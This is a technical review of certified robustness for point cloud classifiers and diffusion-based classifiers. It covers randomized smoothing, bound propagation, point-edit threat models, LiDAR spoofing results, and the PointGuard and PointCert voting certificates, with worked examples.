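# Certified robustness for point cloud models and for classifiers built on generative models

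## What a robustness certificate is, and what point clouds and generative classifiers change

A robustness certificate is a proof that no alteration of a stated kind and size can change the label that a particular classifier gives to a particular input. Such proofs are needed because of adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to make a model get them wrong. A network that labels a photograph correctly will often mislabel an altered copy that people can't distinguish from the original.

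Researchers first built certification methods for image classifiers, then extended them to point clouds (sets of 3D points, such as a laser scanner produces) and to generative classifiers, which pick a label by estimating how probable the input would be under each class. Moving to point clouds changes the input, while work on generative classifiers changes the model and mostly still uses images.

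### A proof and a failed attack

If a model withstands an attack meant to test its robustness, this shows only that the particular attack failed, as Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) point out in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. Stronger attacks later broke many defences that had looked sound. Lorenz, Ruoss and colleagues (2021) report the same history for point cloud defences in *Robustness Certification for Point Cloud Models*.

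A certificate replaces the search for a successful attack with a bound that holds across a threat model, the exact set of alterations it covers, for instance "every pixel may change by at most 0.01". *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020) defines the problem as minimising a margin, the score of the correct class minus the score of some other class, over every allowed input. If the minimum is above zero for every other class, the label cannot change. An attack gives an upper bound on that minimum, since any altered input shows that the margin can fall at least that far, while a certifier gives a lower bound. Accuracy under attack therefore overestimates the true robustness, and certified accuracy underestimates it.

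Cohen and colleagues define certified accuracy as the share of test inputs that the model both classifies correctly and certifies at a given size of alteration. Lorenz and colleagues divide by the number of correctly classified objects instead, which gives a higher figure. If a model classifies 80 of 100 objects correctly and certifies 60 of those 80, its certified accuracy is 60% by the first definition and 75% by the second, so results from two papers are directly comparable only if they use the same denominator.

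*Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) calls a verifier (the program that attempts the proof) sound if it never accepts an input whose predicted class an allowed alteration could change, and complete if it never rejects a robust input. Li and colleagues note that complete verification is NP-complete and that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee even a constant fraction of the true robust radius. Practical methods are therefore mostly sound but incomplete. An input certified by a sound but incomplete method is robust, but one it fails to certify may be either fragile or robust with a proof too loose to show it.

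The guarantee can also be deterministic or probabilistic. A deterministic certificate is correct whenever its proof is correct. A probabilistic certificate relies on random samples, and the probability that it wrongly certifies a fragile input is at most a chosen α, often 0.001. With that α, a test set of 1,000 inputs would have at most one wrong certificate on average.

### Bound propagation on three neurons

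Many deterministic certificates for neural networks come from bound propagation. As Lorenz and colleagues describe it, this method encloses all allowed inputs in a simple shape, pushes the shape through the network layer by layer, and checks that every output inside the final shape has the right label.

A network with two hidden neurons and one output is enough to see it work, and to see it fail. Let the inputs be x₁ and x₂, and let the hidden neurons compute

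a = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and b = max(0, x₁ − x₂).

The function max(0, ·) is the ReLU, a standard nonlinearity. The output m = a − b − 0.2 represents the score of "chair" minus the score of "table". At the input (0.6, 0.4), a = 1.0, b = 0.2 and m = 0.6, so the answer is "chair". Suppose an attacker can move each coordinate by up to 0.2.

The crudest version tracks one interval per neuron. With x₁ in [0.4, 0.8] and x₂ in [0.2, 0.6], a lies in [0.6, 1.4] and b in [0, 0.6]. These intervals allow a margin as low as 0.6 − 0.6 − 0.2 = −0.2, so the certificate fails. No input produces that margin, since a = 0.6 requires x₁ = 0.4 while b = 0.6 requires x₁ = 0.8, but bounding each neuron separately discards this dependence between a and b.

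A linear relaxation keeps some of it. Here x₁ + x₂ is always positive, so a = x₁ + x₂ exactly. The input to b runs from −0.2 to 0.6, and over that range the ReLU lies below the straight line joining its two end points, which gives b ≤ 0.75(x₁ − x₂) + 0.15. Substituting both into the output,

m ≥ 0.25x₁ + 1.75x₂ − 0.35,

and the right-hand side is smallest at x₁ = 0.4, x₂ = 0.2, where it equals 0.1. That is above zero, so the label "chair" is certain.

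| Allowed movement per coordinate | Lowest margin by intervals | By linear relaxation | True lowest margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.20 | −0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 0.25 | −0.40 | −0.05 | 0.10 |

In the last row, the network is robust but neither method can prove it. Intervals certify this input for movements below 0.15 and the linear relaxation for movements below about 0.23, while the true limit is 0.30. In a deep network, the slack in each layer's bounds carries into the next layer. Tighter bounds also take more computation. In the comparison by Li and colleagues, the work grows with the square of the layer width for intervals and with the cube for linear bounds of this kind.

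### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing works without analyzing the network. It runs any classifier, called the base classifier, on many copies of the input, each with fresh Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added to every coordinate. The majority label is the output of a new, smoothed classifier. The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier.

Suppose the winning class takes a share of at least pA of all possible noisy copies, and every other class at most pB. Cohen and colleagues proved that the vote cannot change for any alteration whose Euclidean length (ℓ₂ norm) is below

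R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The two-class case shows why. An alteration of length d shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by d. Among all base classifiers that give the winner a share pA before the shift, the one that loses the most votes has a flat decision boundary at right angles to the shift, and its share falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − d/σ). That stays above one half as long as d < σΦ⁻¹(pA), which is the formula with pB = 1 − pA. The result is also tight: for any longer alteration there exists a base classifier with the same vote shares whose majority flips.

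Nobody can compute pA exactly for a neural network, so the procedure estimates it:

1. Draw a small batch of noisy copies (100 in the experiments of Cohen and colleagues) and note which class wins.
2. Draw a fresh, much larger batch of N copies and count the votes for that class.
3. Compute a Clopper-Pearson lower bound on pA, an exact confidence bound for a proportion, at error α.
4. If the bound exceeds one half, set pB = 1 − pA and report R. Otherwise abstain.

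With 9,000 votes out of 10,000 and α = 0.001, the lower bound on pA is about 0.89, which gives a radius of about 0.31 at σ = 0.25.

Even when every vote agrees, the number of samples N limits the radius that can be certified. The true pA might be 1, which would make the radius infinite, but the best lower bound available from N samples is α^(1/N). For N = 10,000 and α = 0.001, this bound is about 0.9993 and Φ⁻¹ of it is about 3.20, so no radius above about 0.80 can be certified at σ = 0.25, however good the model is. The table gives the maximum certifiable radius for other settings, all at α = 0.001.

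| Samples N | Highest provable pA | Ceiling at σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 0.62 | 1.23 | 2.46 |
| 10,000 | 0.9993 | 0.80 | 1.60 | 3.20 |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 0.95 | 1.91 | 3.81 |

Ten times the computation increases the largest radius that can be certified only slightly. On a plot of certified accuracy against radius, the curve drops abruptly to zero at this limit, which is easy to mistake for a weakness of the model. Increasing the noise level σ raises the limit, but noisier copies are harder to classify, so accuracy at small radii falls.

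The shortcut pB = 1 − pA can also shrink the certified radius. If the winner has 45% of the votes and the runner-up 20%, the shortcut certifies nothing, while the full formula gives a radius of about 0.09 at σ = 0.25. The full formula requires bounding several vote shares at once, and the error α has to cover all of them. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Caillon and colleagues, 2025) shows with a counterexample that splitting α in two is not enough. It divides α by the number of classes instead, and also proposes grouping the classes to make this correction smaller. When a certificate uses two separate bounds, it is worth checking for that division.

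Smoothing is attractive because the base classifier can be any size. Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy images, because a classifier trained only on clean images classifies noisy ones poorly. They certified 49% of a sample of ImageNet photographs at radius 0.5, which took 110 seconds per image with N = 100,000. On pixels scaled from 0 to 1, a radius of 1.0 allows one pixel to change from black to white, or 100 pixels to shift by 25 of their 255 levels.

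In deployment, the prediction step also works from a finite sample, so an attacker who stays just inside the radius can push the vote close to a tie and make the system abstain often. The user may then get no answer, even though the certified label hasn't changed.

### Point clouds and PointNet

A point cloud describes an object as an unordered set of points, each with three coordinates, whereas an image has a fixed grid of pixels. The same cloud of n points can be listed in n! different orders. *PointNet* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2016) handles this by putting each point separately through the same small network, which turns its three coordinates into K numbers (K = 1,024 in their design). Global max pooling then takes the largest value of each number over all points, and a final classifier computes the label from these K maxima. The label does not depend on the order of the points because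 the maxima don't. The full design adds two small alignment networks, which raise accuracy from 87.1% to 89.2% on the benchmark ModelNet40.

If a cloud has three points with features (0.9, 0.1), (0.2, 0.7) and (0.5, 0.6), max pooling gives the vector (0.9, 0.7). Deleting the third point does not change this vector, because that point supplies neither maximum. Adding a point with features (0.8, 0.3) does not change it either, but adding one with features (0.95, 0) does. Qi and colleagues call the points that supply the maxima the critical points. They proved that a network of this form gives the same output for every cloud that keeps the critical points and adds only points whose features are at or below the existing maxima.

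This is already a small robustness theorem, though a weaker one than it looks. The number of critical points is at most K, but with K = 1,024 and the usual 1,024 input points, every point could be critical. In practice many points are redundant. When Qi and colleagues dropped half of them at random, accuracy fell by only 3.8 percentage points. But an attacker would target the critical points, and the theorem guarantees nothing about a cloud that has lost one. The max operation also makes bound propagation harder, since it has to relax a maximum over hundreds or thousands of values.

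(In robotics, "certifiable" point cloud registration is a different subject: there a certificate proves that an estimated pose is the globally optimal solution, as in Holmes, Goudar and Barfoot (2026), in *Following a Unique Path*.)

Two datasets are standard tests of point cloud classification. One of them, ModelNet40, has 12,311 computer-aided design models in 40 categories, with 9,843 for training and 2,468 for testing. It is part of the larger ModelNet collection, which *3D ShapeNets* (2014) introduced. The collection's builders downloaded models from the web and removed mislabelled and unrealistic ones by hand. Researchers usually sample 1,024 points from the surface of each model and scale the object to fit in a sphere of radius 1, so a movement of 0.05 is 5% of that radius.

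ScanObjectNN, from *Revisiting Point Cloud Classification* (Uy, Pham and colleagues, 2019), is less tidy. Its 2,902 objects in 15 categories come from scans of real rooms, with holes, occlusion and bits of neighbouring furniture. In that paper, a PointNet trained and tested on these scans reached 79.2% accuracy on cleanly cut-out objects and 68.2% on the hardest variant. When trained on ModelNet40 instead and tested on the cut-out scans, it reached 42.3% over the 11 categories that the two datasets share. This gap matters for certification because a certificate covers only the alterations in its threat model, so a high certified accuracy on ModelNet40 is no evidence of how the same model would perform on real scans. Both datasets remain in use, for example in *Enhancing point cloud analysis via neighbor aggregation correction* (2025).

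### Generative classifiers

An ordinary, discriminative classifier maps an input straight to class scores. A generative classifier first estimates p(x | y), how likely the input x would be if its class were y, and then applies Bayes' rule:

p(y | x) = p(x | y)p(y) / Σ p(x | y′)p(y′), with the sum over all classes y′.

If all classes are equally common, the predicted label is the class with the highest likelihood. With two classes and log likelihoods of −100 and −102, the first class gets probability 0.88. Nobody can compute these likelihoods exactly for images, so a diffusion classifier approximates them using a diffusion model, which is an image generator trained to remove noise. The classifier has the model denoise the input under each class and estimates the likelihoods from the model's errors.

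In *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024) argue that generative classifiers should be more robust because a generative model has to account for the whole image, while discriminative training rewards shortcuts, features that separate the classes in the training data but break under small changes. Diffusion classifiers had held up well against known attacks, but the earlier defences show that this is weak evidence of robustness. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger attack might still break them.

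The work on diffusion classifiers uses the familiar threat model, a Euclidean ball around an image, and its main results use Gaussian smoothing with the same radius formula. Each vote takes more computation, because every noisy copy needs a likelihood estimate for each candidate class. Compute limited the experiments to N = 10,000 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and N = 1,000 on ImageNet images of 64 by 64 pixels. At σ = 0.25 and α = 0.001, the largest certifiable radius on ImageNet is therefore 0.62, however well the diffusion model performs.

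## Stating what an attacker may do to a point cloud

The threat model for an image is usually a norm and a radius. Because the pixel grid is fixed, subtracting one image from another gives a vector of fixed length, and the norm of that vector measures how much the image was changed. Some verifiers also cover attackers who rotate the image.

Point clouds have no default distance for measuring an attacker's changes. If a cloud consists of the points (0, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 0), listing them in reverse order gives a Euclidean distance of √2 between the two lists, although the cloud is unchanged. *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks* (2023) proposes distances that ignore such reorderings. For a point cloud, this means the smallest distance over all ways of pairing up the points. That works only if both clouds have the same number of points, and an attacker can add or remove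 points. Anyone who wants a certificate must therefore first decide which changes it should cover.

### Three families of alterations

One option is to let the attacker add, delete or replace a few points and put the new ones anywhere. Liu, Jia and Gong (2021), in *PointGuard*, and Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *PointCert*, measure these point edits by the same perturbation size,

d(P, P′) = max(|P|, |P′|) − |P ∩ P′|,

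where |P| and |P′| are the numbers of points before and after the attack and |P ∩ P′| is the number of points that both clouds share. Adding 10 points to a cloud of 1,000 gives 1,010 − 1,000 = 10. Deleting 10 gives 1,000 − 990 = 10. Replacing 10 also gives 10, even though each replacement is a deletion plus an addition. In general, an attacker who adds a points and deletes b of them produces d = max(a, b), so a certificate for d ≤ 10 covers ten additions and ten deletions at once. A replaced point counts as one edit whether it moved by a millimetre or across the whole object.

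Both papers also certify robustness against weaker attackers, who can only add points or only delete them. The certified numbers can be larger for these attackers because the guarantee is narrower, so a perturbation size is hard to interpret without knowing which operations it covers.

A different threat model keeps the number of points fixed and lets every point move a little. The limit can apply to the Euclidean norm over all 3n coordinates, which Gaussian smoothing certifies, or to each coordinate separately. Lorenz and colleagues use a per-coordinate limit of 0.01, roughly 1% of the object's size. They relate this limit to the Hausdorff distance, the largest gap between a point in either cloud and its nearest neighbour in the other. The two are not interchangeable, because an attacker can add a hundred points right next to an existing one and barely change the Hausdorff distance, but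 no certificate for moving a fixed set of points covers that.

The remaining family consists of transformations of the whole object, with one formula for all points and a stated range for each parameter. Lorenz and colleagues define four:

| Transformation | New position of the point (x, y, z) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation about the z-axis | (x cos θ − y sin θ, x sin θ + y cos θ, z) | θ = 1° moves a point at distance 1 from the axis by 0.017 |
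| Shear | (x + θ₁z, y + θ₂z, z) | θ₁ = 0.02 moves a point at height 1 sideways by 0.02 |
| Taper | (sx, sy, z), with s = 1 + θ₂z + ½θ₁²z | θ₂ = 0.1 widens the object by 10% at height 1 and narrows it by 10% at height −1 |
| Twist | as rotation, with the angle θz in place of θ | θ = 10° turns the top of a unit sphere by 10° and the bottom by 10° the other way |

This attacker controls one or a few numbers instead of 3n coordinates, which is why certified rotations can be as large as 60°.

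### Converting one limit into another

The table below lists the sizes of several alterations to the same cloud, measured in different ways. The cloud has 1,024 points in a sphere of radius 1. For the rotations, the root-mean-square distance of the points from the axis is 0.5, and no point lies exactly on the axis.

| Alteration | Edited points d | Euclidean size over all coordinates | Largest movement of one point |
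|---|---|---|---|
| One point moved to the opposite side | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Every point moved by 0.0625 | 1,024 | 2 | 0.0625 |
| Rotation by 1° | 1,024 | 0.28 | 0.017 |
| Rotation by 60° | 1,024 | 16 | 1 |
| One point added | 1 | undefined | undefined |

The top two rows have the same Euclidean size, since 0.0625 × √1,024 = 2, but one edits a single point and the other edits them all. A certificate for a limited number of edited points therefore does not cover even a 1° rotation. A certified Euclidean radius of 0.3 would cover that rotation but not the 60° one. A certificate for every rotation up to 60° does not cover moving only one point by 0.001.

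A certified Euclidean radius can be converted into a number of replaced points if the distance each point moves is bounded. If k replaced points each move at most a distance λ, the Euclidean size of the change is at most λ√k, so a certified radius δ covers δ²/λ² replaced points, rounded down. Liu and colleagues use this formula for ModelNet40 with λ = 2√3, the diagonal of a cube with side 2. One replaced point then needs a radius of 3.46, and 30 need about 19. At their noise level of σ = 0.5, Gaussian smoothing with 100,000 samples cannot certify a radius above 1.91 for any model. The certified accuracy of 0% they report for smoothing against 30 replaced points therefore follows from the conversion alone. Even with λ = 2, the diameter of the unit sphere, it would be zero for a single replaced point. The comparison shows that smoothing certifies against a limit on the total size of the movement,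 not on the number of replaced points, and it gives little evidence of how well smoothing handles small movements. No conversion exists for added or deleted points, because Gaussian smoothing needs an input of fixed size.

Even within one family, a radius must be reported with the number of points. A Euclidean radius of 0.5 lets every point of a 64-point cloud move by 0.0625 at the same time, but every point of a 1,024-point cloud by only 0.016. A limit of 0.01 on each coordinate of a 1,024-point cloud allows changes of Euclidean size up to 0.55, so a radius of 0.5 does not cover all of them.

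### Attacks on classifiers

Undefended classifiers are very sensitive to point edits. In the PointCert experiments, adding or modifying 1 point out of 10,000 substantially lowered an undefended model's accuracy. Liu and colleagues reduced PointNet's accuracy to 0% by modifying 30 of 2,048 points, about 1.5% of the cloud.

Deletion did much less damage in both papers, and both conclude that the known deletion attacks are too weak. Max pooling may also be part of the reason. An added point can raise a feature's maximum to any value the network can produce, while a deletion can lower it only to the next-highest value in the cloud. PointNet may therefore be more robust to deletion, but a failed attack doesn't prove that it is.

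Rotations are also a real threat, though a widely repeated figure overstates how small they can be. Lorenz and colleagues cite a 95% success rate for 3D rotations of ±2.81°, and infer that certification of the same model cannot go beyond such angles. The figure comes from Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *On Isometry Robustness of Deep 3D Point Cloud Models under Adversarial Attacks*, who ran two attacks. One only rotates the object. It draws an angle for each of the three axes, up to 100 times per object, and learns as it goes which angles tend to fool the model. The other starts from the best rotation found and then uses the model's gradients to adjust all nine entries of the 3 × 3 matrix, so that it stretches and skews the object as well. These are the success rates against PointNet on ModelNet40, among objects that the model otherwise classifies correctly:

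| Angle range per axis | Rotation only | Rotation plus distortion |
|---|---|---|
| ±2.81° | 5.5% | 95.5% |
| ±5.63° | 18.0% | 98.2% |
| ±11.25° | 69.5% | 99.8% |
| ±22.5° | 98.2% | 99.9% |

The 95% figure is for the attack with distortion, and the distortion isn't negligible. Zhao and colleagues measure it by the largest relative change in any squared length. This averaged 0.356 among the objects they had to distort at ±2.81°, enough to make some lengths 16% longer or 20% shorter. A certificate for rotations doesn't cover a matrix that changes lengths.

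With rotation alone, at most 94.5% of the correctly classified objects can be certified at ±2.81° and at most 30.5% at ±11.25°, because the attack succeeds on the rest. These limits apply only to that PointNet, and Lorenz and colleagues certified a simpler version trained on fewer points. The range applies to each axis separately, so three rotations of 2.81° can combine into one of nearly 4.9°.

### Physical attacks on LiDAR

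Automated vehicles produce point clouds with LiDAR sensors, which measure distance by timing reflected laser pulses. An attacker at the roadside can interfere with the pulses without access to the vehicle's software. *ATLAS* (Zhang, Panse and colleagues, 2026) lists what attack hardware has achieved so far. An early device injected 140 points, a later one injected 4,200, and a third injected 16,000 by electromagnetic interference. Another device, which fires only while the sensor scans a chosen target, removed 90% to 100% of the points in sectors 10° to 60° wide.

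These are point edits, but the budgets are far larger than 1 or 30 points. Injecting a phantom car also removes points, because the car hides whatever stands behind it, so the ATLAS simulation deletes the real points in its shadow. A certificate therefore has to allow mixed edits, not just additions. If the phantom has 800 points and hides 500, then d = 800. If an attacker removes every point of an object, no classifier can work out the label from what is left, so there is nothing to certify.

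ATLAS applies both attacks to recorded drives and tests nine detectors. Detectors locate objects in a whole scene, so they need their own threat model. In the hardest injection setting, with 500 to 1,000 points forming a phantom parked car, the detectors accepted 32% to 54% of the phantoms. When the removal attack cleared a 20° sector, they missed 94% to 100% of the targets. The detectors least affected by removal tended to accept the most phantoms. One likely cause is a common training technique that pastes copies of objects into other scenes, which closely resembles injection. These results come from simulations, and Zhang and colleagues still want to check the ranking of detectors against real spoofing hardware.

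A similar trade-off occurs with random damage. *Point-Selection Fine-Tuning Framework for Robust Point Cloud Classification* (Li, Ma and Yin, 2026) discards the points that influence the network most, on the theory that these are often outliers. For Point-BERT, a pre-trained network, this reduced the error score under jitter (small random movements) from 1.503 to 0.503 but raised it under rotation from 1.316 to 1.591. A defence tuned to one family of changes may therefore not help with another.

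Spoofing doesn't require a laser. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) uses ordinary mirrors to make objects disappear and to create false ones, which again amounts to mixed point edits. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) describes jamming, in which a source that pulses much faster than the sensor gives nearly every laser shot several false returns, and the cloud becomes close to random noise. Jamming exceeds any useful limit on an attacker's edits because it changes almost all the points by arbitrary distances.

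Other attacks do not fit neatly into any of these families. *OBJVanish* (2025) alters 3D models of pedestrians so that detectors in a driving simulator miss them. This changes the surface the points come from, so most points may move at once, and not necessarily by small amounts. *DisorientLiDAR* (2025) lists backdoors among attacks. In a backdoor attack, the attacker tampers with the classifier itself, so certificates about inputs do not apply.

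Small independent movements of every point are the hardest to justify physically. *OBJVanish* points out that attacks on point coordinates depend on acquired sensor data, which makes them hard to carry out in practice. An attacker who can shift each point separately probably has access to the data stream and could do more damage. The threat model still makes sense as a worst-case bound on measurement noise. Rotations, by contrast, need no equipment. Zhao and colleagues fooled PointNet with a tilted traffic cone, and they also mention that imperfect sensor calibration in cars can cause small geometric errors.

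### Before or after preprocessing

Before a point cloud reaches the classifier, the usual pipeline centres it at the origin and then scales it to the unit sphere, and often keeps only a sample of the points. A certificate proved for the cloud that enters the network covers an attacker who acts after these steps, but a LiDAR attacker acts before them.

For point edits, a guarantee for the normalized cloud may not hold for the raw cloud. Suppose a cloud has 1,000 points within distance 1 of its centre, and an attacker adds one point at distance 10. The centre moves by only 0.01, but the scale factor grows to almost 10, so the object shrinks to about a tenth of its size. This edit gives d = 1 in the raw cloud but d = 1,001 in the normalized cloud, because every original point has moved. A certificate for 50 edits of the normalized cloud therefore does not cover this one added point.

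The pipeline can avoid the problem by using a centre and scale that do not depend on the points, or by normalizing inside the base classifier, after the certified procedure has split or sampled the raw cloud. Voting certificates that group points by their coordinates need one of these designs, because rescaling the cloud would move every point to a new group.

If points move only slightly before normalization, they also move only slightly after it. If every point of a raw cloud with radius 1 moves by a Euclidean distance of at most ε, the centre moves by at most ε, the radius changes by at most 2ε, and no normalized point moves by more than 4ε/(1 − 2ε). A limit of 0.01 per point before normalization therefore requires a certificate for about 0.041 per point after it. The physical distance that a normalized distance represents also depends on the object's size. A movement of 0.01 in normalized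 units is 2 centimetres for a car with a radius of 2 metres and 5 millimetres for a chair with a radius of half a metre.

Lorenz and colleagues leave translation and scaling out of their threat models because normalization cancels them, and Zhao and colleagues leave out translation for the same reason. This assumes that the attacker acts before preprocessing. But Lorenz and colleagues certify transformations applied after preprocessing, just before the cloud enters the network. The order makes no difference for rotation, since centring and rescaling a rotated object gives the same result as rotating the centred and rescaled one. The order matters for the other transformations. For example, a shear of 0.02 can change the object's radius by about 1%, and rescaling afterwards would pass that change on to every point. The effect of tapering or twisting depends on where height zero lies, which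 centring can change.

Sampling changes how many edited points reach the network. If an attacker edits 50 of 10,000 points and the pipeline then draws 1,024 at random, the sample contains about five edited points on average. A certificate for five edits of the sampled cloud does not cover this attack, since an unlucky draw could include all 50. The proof can use the low probability of such a draw only if the random draw is part of the certified classifier, as in PointGuard. Some pipelines instead select points that lie far apart. An outlier is then almost certain to be selected and may change which other points are selected.

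The PointCert experiments keep up to 10,000 points per cloud to match an attacker who edits the data before the number of points is reduced, while the PointGuard experiments use clouds of 2,048 points. Fifty edits are 0.5% of a 10,000-point cloud and 2.4% of a 2,048-point cloud, so certifying the same number of edits in both means defending against quite different attackers.

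## Certifying against added, deleted and replaced points

PointGuard and PointCert are the two main certified defences against point edits, and both work by voting. The base classifier labels many small parts of the cloud separately, and the label with the most votes wins. An edited point can affect only some of the votes, so if the winner's lead is large enough for the number of edited points, no choice of edits can change the result. Neither proof depends on the base classifier's internal structure, so any network can serve as the base classifier.

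### PointGuard: voting over random subsets

PointGuard draws a random subset of k points from the cloud, labels the subset with the base classifier, and repeats this many times. Liu and colleagues used k = 16 on clouds of 2,048 points. If an attacker replaces 30 of those points, a subset of 16 contains 0.23 replaced points on average, and 79% of subsets contain none.

The certificate can be derived by counting subsets. C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k points out of n. Of the C(n, k) subsets of the original cloud, a share pA gets the winning label and a share pB gets the runner-up. After the attack, the cloud has t points, s of which are also in the original.

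The C(s, k) subsets that contain only shared points exist before and after the attack, and their labels don't change. The attack removes the other C(n, k) − C(s, k) original subsets, and in the worst case all of them had voted for the winner. It also creates C(t, k) − C(s, k) new subsets, which in the worst case all vote for the runner-up. The winner stays ahead if its lead exceeds the sum of these two losses:

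(pA − pB) C(n, k) > C(n, k) + C(t, k) − 2C(s, k).

This is the condition in PointGuard's main theorem, although Liu and colleagues prove it with the Neyman-Pearson lemma, which describes the best way to tell two probability distributions apart. The condition is simpler for an attacker limited to one kind of edit. Let q = C(n − r, k)/C(n, k), the share of subsets that avoid r particular points.

| Attacker may | The lead pA − pB must exceed |
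|---|---|
| Replace r points | 2(1 − q) |
| Delete r points | 1 − q |
| Add r points | C(n + r, k)/C(n, k) − 1 |

Replacement is the hardest case, since whenever the condition holds for r replaced points, it also holds for every mixture of edits with perturbation size r. With 30 replacements, q = 0.79 and the lead must exceed 0.42, so a vote of 72% to 28% is enough but 70% to 30% is not.

A cloud of 2,048 points has far too many subsets of size 16 to classify them all, so PointGuard estimates the shares:

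1. Draw N random subsets (10,000 in the experiments) and count the votes for each label.
2. Compute a Clopper-Pearson lower bound on the winner's share and an upper bound on the share of every other label. Give each bound an error of α/c, where c is the number of classes.
3. Set pB to the largest of the upper bounds, or to 1 − pA if that is smaller.
4. Abstain if pA is not above pB. Otherwise find the largest r that satisfies the condition, by binary search.

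Anyone implementing step 2 should check the paper's formula for the upper bound, which uses the Beta distribution parameters for the lower bound. For a label with Nᵢ votes, the paper gives these as Nᵢ and N − Nᵢ + 1, whereas the standard upper bound uses Nᵢ + 1 and N − Nᵢ. With 10,000 votes the difference is tiny, but the printed formula is undefined for a label with no votes.

Liu and colleagues also proved that the bound is tight. For any larger number of edits, some base classifier with the same vote shares can be attacked so that the winner loses or ties. They mention using knowledge of the actual classifier as a way to certify against more edits.

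On ModelNet40, with PointNet as the base classifier and α = 0.0001, they report the certified accuracies below. The required leads follow from the formulas above.

| Edits to a cloud of 2,048 points | Subsets without an edited point | Required lead | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 deleted | 67% | 0.33 | 73.4% |
| 30 replaced | 79% | 0.42 | 69.7% |
| 100 deleted | 45% | 0.55 | 64.3% |
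| 150 deleted | 29% | 0.71 | 53.5% |

The kind of edit matters only through the lead it requires, which is why 30 replacements fall between 50 and 100 deletions.

DUP-Net, an uncertified defence that removes outliers and then fills in the point cloud, reached 76.1%, 67.7% and 57.7% accuracy when a known attack deleted 50, 100 and 150 points. PointGuard's figures are only 3 to 4 percentage points lower, and they hold against every attack that deletes the same numbers of points.

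The base classifier must work on very sparse input, so Liu and colleagues trained theirs on random subsets. This raised certified accuracy substantially compared with training on whole clouds. A smaller k lowers accuracy when there is no attack, but makes certified accuracy drop to zero more slowly as the number of edits grows. N and α made little difference once both were large enough.

### PointCert: one sub-cloud per point

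In PointGuard, the same point can appear in many subsets. PointCert puts each point into exactly one part, using a hash function, which turns any string of text into a large number that looks random but is always the same for the same string. Zhang and colleagues describe the procedure as follows:

1. Write the coordinates of each point as text, apply the hash function MD5, and divide the result by m. The remainder is the number of the sub-cloud that receives the point.
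2. Have the base classifier label every sub-cloud that isn't empty.
3. Count the votes. If two labels tie, the one that comes earlier in a fixed list of classes wins.

The procedure involves no random draws, so the certificate is deterministic. The hash uses a point's coordinates instead of its position in the file, because a point cloud has no fixed order. With the default m = 400 and clouds of 10,000 points, each sub-cloud has about 25 points. Zhang and colleagues also tried a simple hash based on the mean of a point's coordinates, but its sub-clouds varied more in size than MD5's, and certified accuracy was lower.

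Adding or deleting a point affects one sub-cloud. Replacing a point can affect two, the one the old point leaves and the one the new point enters. Let τ be the maximum number of sub-clouds one edit can affect, so τ = 1 for addition or deletion and τ = 2 for replacement or a mixture of edits. In the worst case, every affected sub-cloud switches its vote from the winner to the runner-up, and each switch shortens the lead by two votes, so t edits can shorten the lead by at most 2τt.

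Let My be the number of votes for the winner. Let M be the highest count among the other labels, after adding one vote to every label that would beat the winner in a tie. The certified number of edits is

t = ⌊(My − M)/(2τ)⌋,

where ⌊·⌋ means rounding down. Suppose that 300 of 400 sub-clouds vote "chair", 60 vote "table" and the rest are spread over other classes. If "chair" wins ties, the certificate covers 240/2 = 120 added or deleted points, or 240/4 = 60 replaced points. At 120 additions the vote could fall to 180 against 180, which "chair" still wins. One more addition could make it 179 against 181. If "table" wins ties, M is 61 and the certificate covers 119 or 59 points.

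This bound is also tight, unless something more is known about the base classifier. In the proof, Zhang and colleagues construct a classifier that gives the same votes on the original cloud and changes its answer on exactly the sub-clouds that the attacker alters. A real attacker can choose which sub-clouds to alter, since MD5 is public. About one position in 400 hashes to any given sub-cloud, and changing the last decimal of a coordinate produces a new hash. The guarantee already allows for this, so it doesn't depend on keeping the hash function secret. The assumption that one extra point among 25 always flips the vote may be pessimistic. A real network will often give the same label, so PointCert is probably more robust than its certificate guarantees.

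The number of sub-clouds, m, limits the size of the certificate, however good the base classifier is. If all 400 sub-clouds of a 10,000-point cloud agree, the certificate covers at most 200 added or deleted points (2% of the cloud) or 100 replaced ones (1%). If the sub-clouds stay the same size, the limit shrinks in proportion to the cloud. A cloud of 1,024 points split into parts of about 25 points has 41 sub-clouds, so the certificate covers at most 20 added or deleted points or 10 replaced ones.

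These numbers are small compared with the number of points that the LiDAR hardware described earlier can inject. Certifying against the early device, which injected 140 points, would require a lead of at least 280 votes out of 400, and the device that injected 4,200 points could affect every sub-cloud.

### Labelling an object from 25 points

Increasing m raises the limit but leaves fewer points in each sub-cloud, so the base classifier makes more mistakes. Zhang and colleagues found that a smaller m gave higher accuracy without an attack, but certified accuracy fell to zero at a smaller number of modified points. PointCert's performance therefore depends on how well the base classifier labels sparse sub-clouds.

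PointCert compared three ways to obtain a base classifier. The simplest is to apply a network trained on whole clouds directly to the sub-clouds. This gave the lowest certified accuracy, because a sub-cloud of 25 points looks quite different from a full object. Training on sub-clouds gave the best results. The trainer splits each training cloud as PointCert does and gives every sub-cloud the label of its object.

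A customer who has bought a standard classifier and can't retrain it can instead put a point completion network in front of it. The network turns each sparse sub-cloud into a full point cloud, which the classifier then labels. Certified accuracy was higher than without completion, but lower than with training on sub-clouds. The certificate remains valid because the proof holds for any base classifier, including a completion network followed by an ordinary classifier. The completion network must process each sub-cloud separately, because if it also used other sub-clouds, one edited point could affect more votes than the proof allows.

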